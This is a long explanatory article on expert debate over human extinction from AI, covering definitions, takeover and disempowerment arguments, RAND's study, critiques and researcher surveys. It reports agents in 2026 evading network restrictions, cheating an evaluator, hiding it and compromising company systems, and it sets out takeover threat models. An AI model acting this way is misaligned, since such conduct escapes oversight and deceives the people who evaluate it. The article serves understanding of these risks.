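# Expert views on human extinction from AI, and why official international reports often leave it out

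## What extinction from AI means, and who writes the official reports

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, cause the death of every human. In the first decades of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised concerns about machines escaping human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of research, describes continuing disagreement among experts. Some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

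Official reports on AI tend to avoid the word "extinction". In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel, a body of 40 experts, warned in its *Preliminary Report* that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". By then, AI researchers had been giving probabilities for such outcomes in surveys for years. The best-known surveys explicitly named human extinction, though they asked for a single probability covering either extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Maria Ressa, one of the UN Panel's two chairs, came closer to that language when she spoke of risks "to our species" in the UN Panel's press release for the launch.

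This contrast may be a contradiction, or it may be the same fear expressed more politely. Telling which requires knowing what each term covers, and authors in the field do not all use the terms the same way.

### The terms

Human extinction is the death of every human being. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper that classifies AI disasters by how they end, does not count an event as extinction if even a small population survives.

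Existential risk includes extinction, but also any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation that some people survive. A standard definition, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", without mentioning humans. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but adds, in a footnote that *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) reproduces, that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. On that reading, it might not be an existential catastrophe if everyone died and admirable machines carried on. Most writing on AI sets this possibility aside and treats human extinction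 as the clearest example of an existential catastrophe.

"Catastrophic" causes more trouble because it is used in two senses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses it broadly, for risks of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Existential risks, including extinction, are a subset of these. Others use the word only for disasters that humanity could recover from. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts recoverable catastrophe in one category, and irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction in three others. The narrow sense is better for comparing texts because it separates recoverable disasters from irreversible ones, but official authors don't necessarily use it. Bengio and colleagues use the broad sense when they mention the extinction of humanity and,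 in the next sentence, refer to "such catastrophic outcomes". So when an official report uses "catastrophic", readers can't tell from the word alone whether it is meant to include extinction.

The term "loss of control" describes a situation without specifying how many people die. Bengio and colleagues use it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The UN Panel defines it more loosely in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), as a situation where humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". This definition has no condition about regaining control, so a system that its operators struggled with for a week and then shut down could meet it but would fail the stricter one. Official texts can therefore use the same phrase for a temporary problem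 or a permanent loss of human control.

Finally, disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the power to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. It need not begin with a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* tracks biological survival, the capacity of civilisation and meaningful human agency separately, because agency can disappear while the other two remain intact, and a death toll would not measure that loss. It is somewhat debatable whether such a world is an existential catastrophe. The argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* depends on the premise that it is, if the disempowerment is permanent, unintended and reaches nearly all humans. Someone who expects the AI systems in charge to build a good future anyway could reject that premise, or at least consider the loss much smaller.

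### Three test cases

A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, would be a catastrophe in either sense of the word, far beyond the several million deaths that *Dimensional Characterization* gives as an example. It would not be extinction, and it would be existential only if civilisation never recovered. Europe lost a larger share of its people to the Black Death and did recover. The death toll also doesn't show whether people lost control of an AI system. If a terrorist group designed the virus with help from a chatbot that followed its instructions, the chatbot was still under its users' control.

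If AI systems decided everything, including what factories make, which laws pass and who gets a loan, people could all survive and live comfortably but be unable to change any of it. This would be disempowerment, and on most definitions an existential catastrophe if it lasted. It can also be a loss of control, even without an attack or revolt. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control because they rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions of society.

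In the last case, everyone is dead, which is both extinction and an existential catastrophe. It is also disempowerment, but only trivially, because dead people can't make decisions. Loss of control is again a separate matter, since commanders could in principle kill everyone in a war planned with AI while keeping control of their systems throughout.

| Term | A tenth of humanity dies | People live on, AI decides everything | Everyone dies |
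|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | No | Yes |
| Existential catastrophe | Only if civilisation never recovers | Yes on most definitions, if permanent | Yes |
| Catastrophe, narrow sense (recoverable) | Yes, if civilisation recovers | No, if permanent | No |
| Catastrophe, broad sense | Yes | Yes, as an upheaval of the global order | Yes |
| Loss of control | Depends on the cause | Yes, if people cannot take control back | Depends on the cause |
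| Disempowerment | No | Yes, if it lasts | Yes |

The row for loss of control matters most for reading official reports, because a report can discuss losing control of AI at length without saying anything about extinction. Extinction could also happen in ways that a chapter on loss of control would not cover.

### How extinction could come about

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little or no human oversight. It uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and sometimes hands parts of the job to other agents. An AI system is misaligned if it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend or value.

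An AI system can be misaligned without anyone intending harm. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. In another experiment, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing people that its answers were correct, but didn't make it more accurate.

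More harmful examples now exist outside the laboratory. Between May and July 2026, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, the agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the UN Panel's page on its brief about the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

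Experts discuss four main routes from AI to extinction:

- Takeover: misaligned systems more capable than people seize control, and humanity dies because it is in the way or because the systems use up what people need to live.
- Misuse: a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to kill on a vast scale, for instance by designing new pathogens.
- Gradual displacement: firms and governments hand one function after another to AI, until the economy no longer needs people and people can no longer secure the means to survive.
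- War or accident: AI speeds up a conflict or fails inside a critical system, and sets off a disaster, such as a nuclear war, that nobody wanted.

These scenarios can overlap. For example, someone might deliberately instruct a system to escape control, which would be misuse that ends in takeover. The scenarios also differ in speed, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* uses that difference to distinguish decisive catastrophes, which happen in one abrupt event, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until it cannot withstand a further shock.

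*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda specifically about human extinction, allows that AI systems could cause it without ever reaching human-level intelligence. It also says that safe and powerful AI could lower the total risk by automating measures against other catastrophes.

### Three kinds of official text

International bodies publish three kinds of text about AI, and a missing word means something different in each.

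In a scientific assessment, appointed experts review existing research for governments and do not recommend policy. If an assessment omits extinction, the experts may have found the evidence too thin, or the subject may have fallen outside their brief. In a negotiated declaration, governments agree on the wording among themselves, as they did with the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. A word may be missing from a declaration because a single government objected, or just because no delegation proposed it. An advisory report sets out what a group of appointed people think governments should do. One example is *Governing AI for Humanity*, which an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General published in 2024. Its authors had reason to concentrate on dangers they could propose a policy for.

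A scientific assessment can originate in a negotiated text, even when no diplomat edits the science. That advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI. According to the UN Panel's website, governments then committed to one in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, and further negotiations followed. The outcome was resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the new body.

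### The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a shared account of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

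Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one representative to an Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the writing team and comments on the draft. The report is for policymakers, and each edition has come out shortly before an international AI summit. It is about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different kinds of task, and covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves matters such as privacy and bias to others.

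At the UN Panel, governments appoint the authors. The General Assembly chose the 40 members for three-year terms, from all five UN regional groups. They serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. The co-chairs are Bengio and Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members first met in March 2026 and released the *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Days later, governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN meeting that the Panel exists to inform. The Panel will deliver its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and can issue shorter thematic briefs in between.

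Its remit covers jobs, health, education, languages, human rights and children's safety, as well as the control of AI systems. But the resolution excludes military AI, and therefore many of the ways AI could lead to extinction through war.

Both groups say their work helps with the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Bengio leads one group and co-leads the other, and two members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. If the two bodies treat extinction differently, disagreement between their chairs is unlikely to be the main reason.

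## The arguments in the research literature

The modern argument began in 1965 with the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

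In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that a superintelligent AI would be docile. He argued that high intelligence can in principle serve any goal, so a system could be brilliant and indifferent to people. He also argued that some things, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with nearly every goal, an idea he called instrumental convergence. For example, a system built only to prove theorems could prove more of them if it stayed switched on and had more computers. Bostrom feared that a system that improved itself fast enough could gain a decisive lead over everyone else before anyone reacted.

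Many critics doubted that AI's abilities would accelerate so sharply and pointed to bottlenecks such as computing power, as *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Several later versions of the argument don't depend on a sudden acceleration.

### The size of the literature

The available counts cover AI safety as a whole, a much wider field than extinction. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, based on titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 of 55,794 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The yearly number rose from 9 papers (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 (8.3%) in 2026, even though one of the three conferences had not yet met that year. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers ten venues, shows a similar rise, from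 34 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025.

The share is smaller across AI research as a whole. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publishing, uses software to sort English-language articles by topic. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total at about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, and warns that the software sometimes includes articles that don't belong. Newer figures suggest a slightly higher share. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine in the same years, roughly a tenth of AI research. That implies about two million AI articles, so safety would make up a little under 3%.

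Few of these papers are about human extinction. In the three-conference count, the largest topic is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers. Scheming and deception, which are much closer to the takeover argument, have 34, and biological risk has three. A plan to score each paper's relevance to existential risk was dropped because language models judged it badly and even human judgements could conflict. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field, likewise found that a significant portion of the papers it covered dealt with safe reinforcement learning, which aims to keep a system from doing damage while it learns by trial and error. The growth in papers shows that safety has become a normal research topic, but it can't show how many researchers accept an argument that AI could cause extinction.

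Conference counts also miss a lot of the relevant work, because it often comes out as reports, books and essays. Some of this work has reached official authors. Bengio and colleagues cite the RAND Corporation's study of extinction from AI and *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes that counts AI among the new threats and concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but can't be ruled out.

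### The takeover argument, premise by premise

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, broke the takeover argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. The premises involve AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would do for those plans.

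Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The short labels in the table are from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique of the argument.

| Premise | What it claims | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
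| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | Some systems in use seek power this way and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
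| Catastrophe | This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Much of the technical disagreement is about how difficult alignment is. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, without directly choosing or understanding the objectives it ends up with. A system that performs well in testing might have the right objectives, or it might have different ones and behave well because that gets it released. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) states that the second possibility requires some systems to know they are AI systems and be able to tell training from real use. Carlsmith still put the premise that alignment is difficult below even odds. He thought ordinary testing would probably expose many problems, and that training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot.

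Disempowerment would also be far from automatic. The world would notice a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and to provoke recalls, laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power. A system seeking power would also have to get money, computers and factories while people and other AI systems tried to stop it. But competition might push firms to keep using systems they had reason to distrust, and if abilities grew very quickly, there would be little time to learn from early failures.

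Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to "about 5%" in his summary. Changing one factor can change the result a lot. Raising the probability for alignment difficulty from 40% to 80% doubles the result to 10.3%, and lowering it to 10% gives 1.3%. If it were certain that such systems will be possible by 2070, the 65% would become 100% and the result would be 7.9%. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for all the factors, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

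In May 2022, a year after making the report public, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also warned that the people he talked to most about the subject were heavily selected for being worried about it. He has since moved to the AI company Anthropic, and wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was still substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought was typical there.

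Carlsmith's six premises don't include human extinction. He mentions it as one way a system could disempower people, but he also notes that a system could get most of its power peacefully, for example by selling useful services. An estimate of extinction risk would replace his last premise with the probability that everyone dies once humanity has lost power. If that probability is 50%, the total is 2.7%, and if it is 10%, the total is about 0.5%. The 50% and 10% are arbitrary, and Carlsmith doesn't estimate this probability himself. The result would also leave out deaths from deliberate misuse, which his argument doesn't cover.

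People often quote a "p(doom)", the informal term for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe, without saying which outcome they mean. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without any AI system trying to take it. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people reasonably well. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems can't run without people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Even very cruel regimes have depended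 on human labour, which limited how badly they could treat everyone and still survive.

AI could remove that dependence. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages stop being the main way people get money, and what people want has less influence on what the economy produces. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Once workers expect a job to disappear, they also have less reason to train for it, which makes them even easier to replace.

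Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice this and stop it. They answer that each system would weaken the defences in the others. Voters might want the state to protect human jobs, for example, but the companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence both the state and public opinion. A government that depends on taxes from AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

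Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of human disempowerment by AI. In relative disempowerment, the milder one, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, because people need substantial resources to live and would have no way left to claim them. They give no probability, and most of the paper is about the loss of influence rather than the deaths that might follow.

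The sociological objection is that people in this scenario are strangely passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such accounts include only feedback that makes things worse, although social movements and conflicts have often changed how people used a technology. People also react to what they expect, so a widespread belief that AI will take everyone's job could set off strikes, bans or political upheaval long before it does.

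This makes a smooth, unopposed slide less likely, so Kulveit and colleagues would need to say more about who resists and why they lose. It doesn't make the future safe, because Jedlička expects major social conflict and thinks the anticipation of advanced AI may cause the most consequential disruption. A country in such a conflict might regulate AI well, or might give it more power in order to win.

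### Could AI kill everyone?

The disempowerment arguments leave open whether AI could physically kill every human being if it tried. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined that question in its 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The report excluded disasters that left survivors able to rebuild.

Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explained the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician looked for such a scenario in nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone,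 not whether it would want to.

- Nuclear war: the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if every existing warhead went off, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- Engineered disease: the team could neither show that this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.
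- Deliberate climate change: ordinary global warming, even if AI sped it up, would not be enough. But the team judged that an actor could in principle make the planet uninhabitable on purpose. In a passage that The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes, the report calls this a "true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, while admitting that AI's role in it was unclear.

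In each case, the AI system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last is a serious constraint today, because data centres and power stations stop working without staff. The report concludes that extinction by these routes is not plausible unless someone or something intends it, and that even then the obstacles are large. Vermeer nevertheless wrote in Scientific American that it was "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill everyone, and that someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

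The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had the order wrong, because an AI system could take control first and kill everyone afterwards. Human conquerors rarely start by killing everyone either. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after a German bombing raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, when nearly all of its nine million inhabitants were still alive. Once in control, an AI system could kill the survivors by any means, with no time limit. The organisation also questions why a system far more capable than people should limit itself to three methods that RAND thought of.

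That is a good objection to reading the RAND study as an estimate of the overall risk. It applies less well to the study's actual question, since a slow extermination after a takeover still requires a system that can run the world without people. The Dutch example is also incomplete, because outside armies ended the occupation after five years, and no outside armies would remain after a worldwide takeover. Losing control would therefore be worse than the comparison suggests, but this doesn't explain why the system would kill people.

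### The case for near-certain extinction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California argue that every human will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with methods like today's. An artificial superintelligence is an AI system better than humanity at nearly every mental task.

Their case begins with how developers make AI. Engineers repeatedly adjust an enormous set of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its motives line by line, and nobody can interpret the result. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for success on hard tasks tends to produce systems that pursue goals persistently, but that there is no reason for those goals to match what the trainers intended. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked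 sweet, energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. An observer who knew only what evolution was selecting for would not have predicted that.

The next step in the argument is that very few possible goals are best served by a world full of healthy, free people. A superintelligence with almost any other goal would have better uses for the land, energy and matter, and people would die as a side effect of what it built. It might also get rid of people because they could build a rival. Humanity would lose the conflict, though no one can predict how, just as an ordinary player will lose to a chess program by moves an onlooker can't predict.

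Finally, engineers normally learn from failures, but a method for controlling superintelligence has to work the first time it is used on a system that could kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems can't fully reproduce that situation. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when such a system will exist, but they want governments to agree on a worldwide halt before it does.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument explains how disempowerment could lead to death, which Carlsmith leaves open, and how everyone could die even if no system aims at extinction. In Carlsmith's terms, if the probabilities for the possibility and incentives premises stay the same and each of the other four premises gets 95%, the product is 42%. Most of the remaining doubt is then about whether anyone will build such systems by 2070. So the disagreement between Carlsmith's 5% and near-certainty is mostly about the premises, not the logic.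 Yudkowsky and Soares think that misalignment is the default and that correction will fail, whereas Carlsmith thinks either claim could turn out to be false.

The weakest step in the argument is from goals that differ from what people intended to goals that are incompatible with human survival. The sweetener example shows that training can have strange results, but people who drink diet cola still mostly care about their children. A system could have odd preferences about many things and still care enough about people to leave them alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that very few of the possible goals include such care, and that nobody knows how to train a system to have them.

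### AI as a normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that people must defeat or contain.

They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A laboratory may produce a better model in months, but hospitals, banks and armies need years to change their procedures, train people, satisfy regulators and find out where the system fails, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Each stage gives people a chance to spot problems. Before anyone trusts a system with something critical, it has to work reliably on less important tasks.

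Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that intelligence is not the same as power. People became powerful largely through tools and institutions, which they can also use AI to strengthen. They can keep control of a system without relying on it to have good values, since engineers already limit what software can reach, monitor what it does and build in ways to shut it off. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether its probability is above zero, and they prefer policies that make society more resilient to many kinds of failure. Elsewhere they have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

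Slow adoption is reassuring about hospitals and power grids, but less so about the companies that build AI, which can use a new system as soon as it works. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were still in training and testing, so customers had not yet had a chance to reject them. The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on also take time and money, and Carlsmith expects competition to weaken them, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that unsafe products also lose customers, and that regulators can make safety a condition of selling. On this point the two sides disagree about institutions at least as much as about AI, and other industries provide examples for both.

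A cruder objection, that AI will not become capable enough, has become less convincing. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* cited the modest gains of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a sign that progress was running out, but models have improved enormously since then. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up better because it rests on how people adopt AI and keep control of it, and doesn't require progress to stall.

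### Would AI systems want that much power?

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the motive. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

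An AI takeover would require the third claim to be true, but most of the arguments support the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI system could value power and still judge that gaining it isn't nearly worth disempowering humanity.

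Misalignment alone doesn't show that AI would cause human extinction. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. The argument depends on systems that put almost no weight on what happens to people, or that pursue another goal so strongly that it outweighs every other concern. The usual examples of systems with the wrong goal come from simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests, whereas language models have learned from a great deal of human moral writing. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

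Thorstad also examines a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which some people take as proof that AI systems will seek power. In a simple example, a system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which leads to several. If each outcome has a value, and those values are shuffled among the outcomes in every possible way, the highest value will usually land on one of the outcomes of carrying on, because there are more of them. In this sense, most sets of values favour staying on and keeping options open.

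But training doesn't set values by shuffling them. Someone who could either help an old woman across the street or rob her might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a person who prefers robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the options gives many more possible criminals, but the actual person is no more likely to commit a crime. If designers train a system reasonably well, the number of bad motives it could have had is little evidence of what its motives are.

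One reply to the cancer example is that a system can know what people consider right without being motivated by it. In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith imagines a system programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would not make it try to win or fight poverty, even after it learned what people mean by "good". A chatbot's polite refusal is also weak evidence of what a system would do if it had real power and a strong reason to hide its aims. Thorstad accepts that hidden goals may be hard to detect, but asks for an argument that they would be extreme enough to motivate a takeover.

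His criticism weakens the case for near-certainty more than it weakens an estimate like Carlsmith's. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires nearly every superintelligence built with current methods to have goals that leave no place for people. Carlsmith's requires only some of the systems in use to seek power on a dangerous scale, and his estimate already includes a 60% chance that the alignment premise is false. How much a few such systems could achieve would depend on how many well-behaved ones opposed them.

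### Multiplying uncertain premises

The more uncertain premises an argument depends on, the less likely they are to all be true. Six premises that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, have a 53% chance of all being true. At 50% each, the chance is below 2%. Small errors in the estimates also compound. If each of Carlsmith's six numbers were a fifth too high, correcting them would lower the total from 5.1% to 1.7%.

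Some people take this as a reason to dismiss long arguments about the future, but the method can also make a risk look too small. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Nearly any outcome seems improbable when split into enough steps, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. For instance, a further loss of control might look much more likely if AI systems had just done a trillion dollars of damage on their own initiative than it does now. Carlsmith acknowledged both problems and tried a version with only three premises. It also came to about 5%, although by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

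A chain of premises also describes only one way for things to go wrong. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* cites work that lays out many separate paths to catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives the probability of one path, and each additional path raises the total. Four independent paths with a 2% chance each would give nearly an 8% chance of at least one happening. The real paths are not independent, since good safety work or a halt to AI development could block several at once, and nobody has a reliable number for any of them. But showing that one path is improbable doesn't show that the overall risk is negligible.

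Arguments like these can settle whether something is possible more easily than how likely it is. RAND needed only one workable scenario to overturn its hypothesis that no extinction threat could be described, and it may have found one. Thorstad could show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given for it without showing that it is false. People who disagree about extinction can use Carlsmith's premises to find out whether they differ over alignment, human institutions or what a powerful system would do with people once it no longer needed them, but they need other evidence to estimate how likely each premise is. Laboratory tests and real incidents can inform some of these estimates, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, so estimates for the later steps still rest mostly on judgement.

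## Surveys of AI researchers

The newest survey of AI researchers suggests that unease about the pace of AI is spreading. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Three years earlier, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 38% a faster one, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The two questions differ too much to measure how far opinion has moved. A researcher might also want a slower pace because of job losses or cyberattacks, without expecting AI to kill everyone.

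### What researchers worry about most

The largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), comes from University College London (UCL) and received replies from more than 4,000 researchers. The team thinks a few powerful voices have pushed public debate towards extreme promises and threats, and wanted to know whether researchers share the concerns that dominate it. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

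Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the team collected these opinions in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the 4,260 respondents may have changed their minds since.

In 2025, a report on the future of AI research from a presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 77% thought designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits was a higher priority than directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. But 70% opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to control such systems fully. Most respondents (76%)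 also said that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

Surveys of priorities don't measure how likely researchers think extinction is, because a researcher can see a real chance of it and still worry more about other problems. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked about eleven possible problems over the next thirty years. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of respondents, and more than 70% said the same of large-scale manipulation of opinion, authoritarian control, worse inequality and dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked only seventh by extreme concern. Yet the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

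Karanam's claim that existential risk is not researchers' main concern is consistent with AI Impacts' claim that many of them take it seriously. An official report based on researchers' priorities would give most of its space to misinformation, inequality and misuse, even if all its authors accepted the 5% estimate.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* puts the number contacted in the first round at 1,634. They had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and about a fifth replied.

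For the second round, in the summer of 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the people who had published at those two conferences in 2021. It received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. In October 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and emailed every author whose address it could find. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. It offered each participant $50, because a trial had shown that payment raised the response rate.

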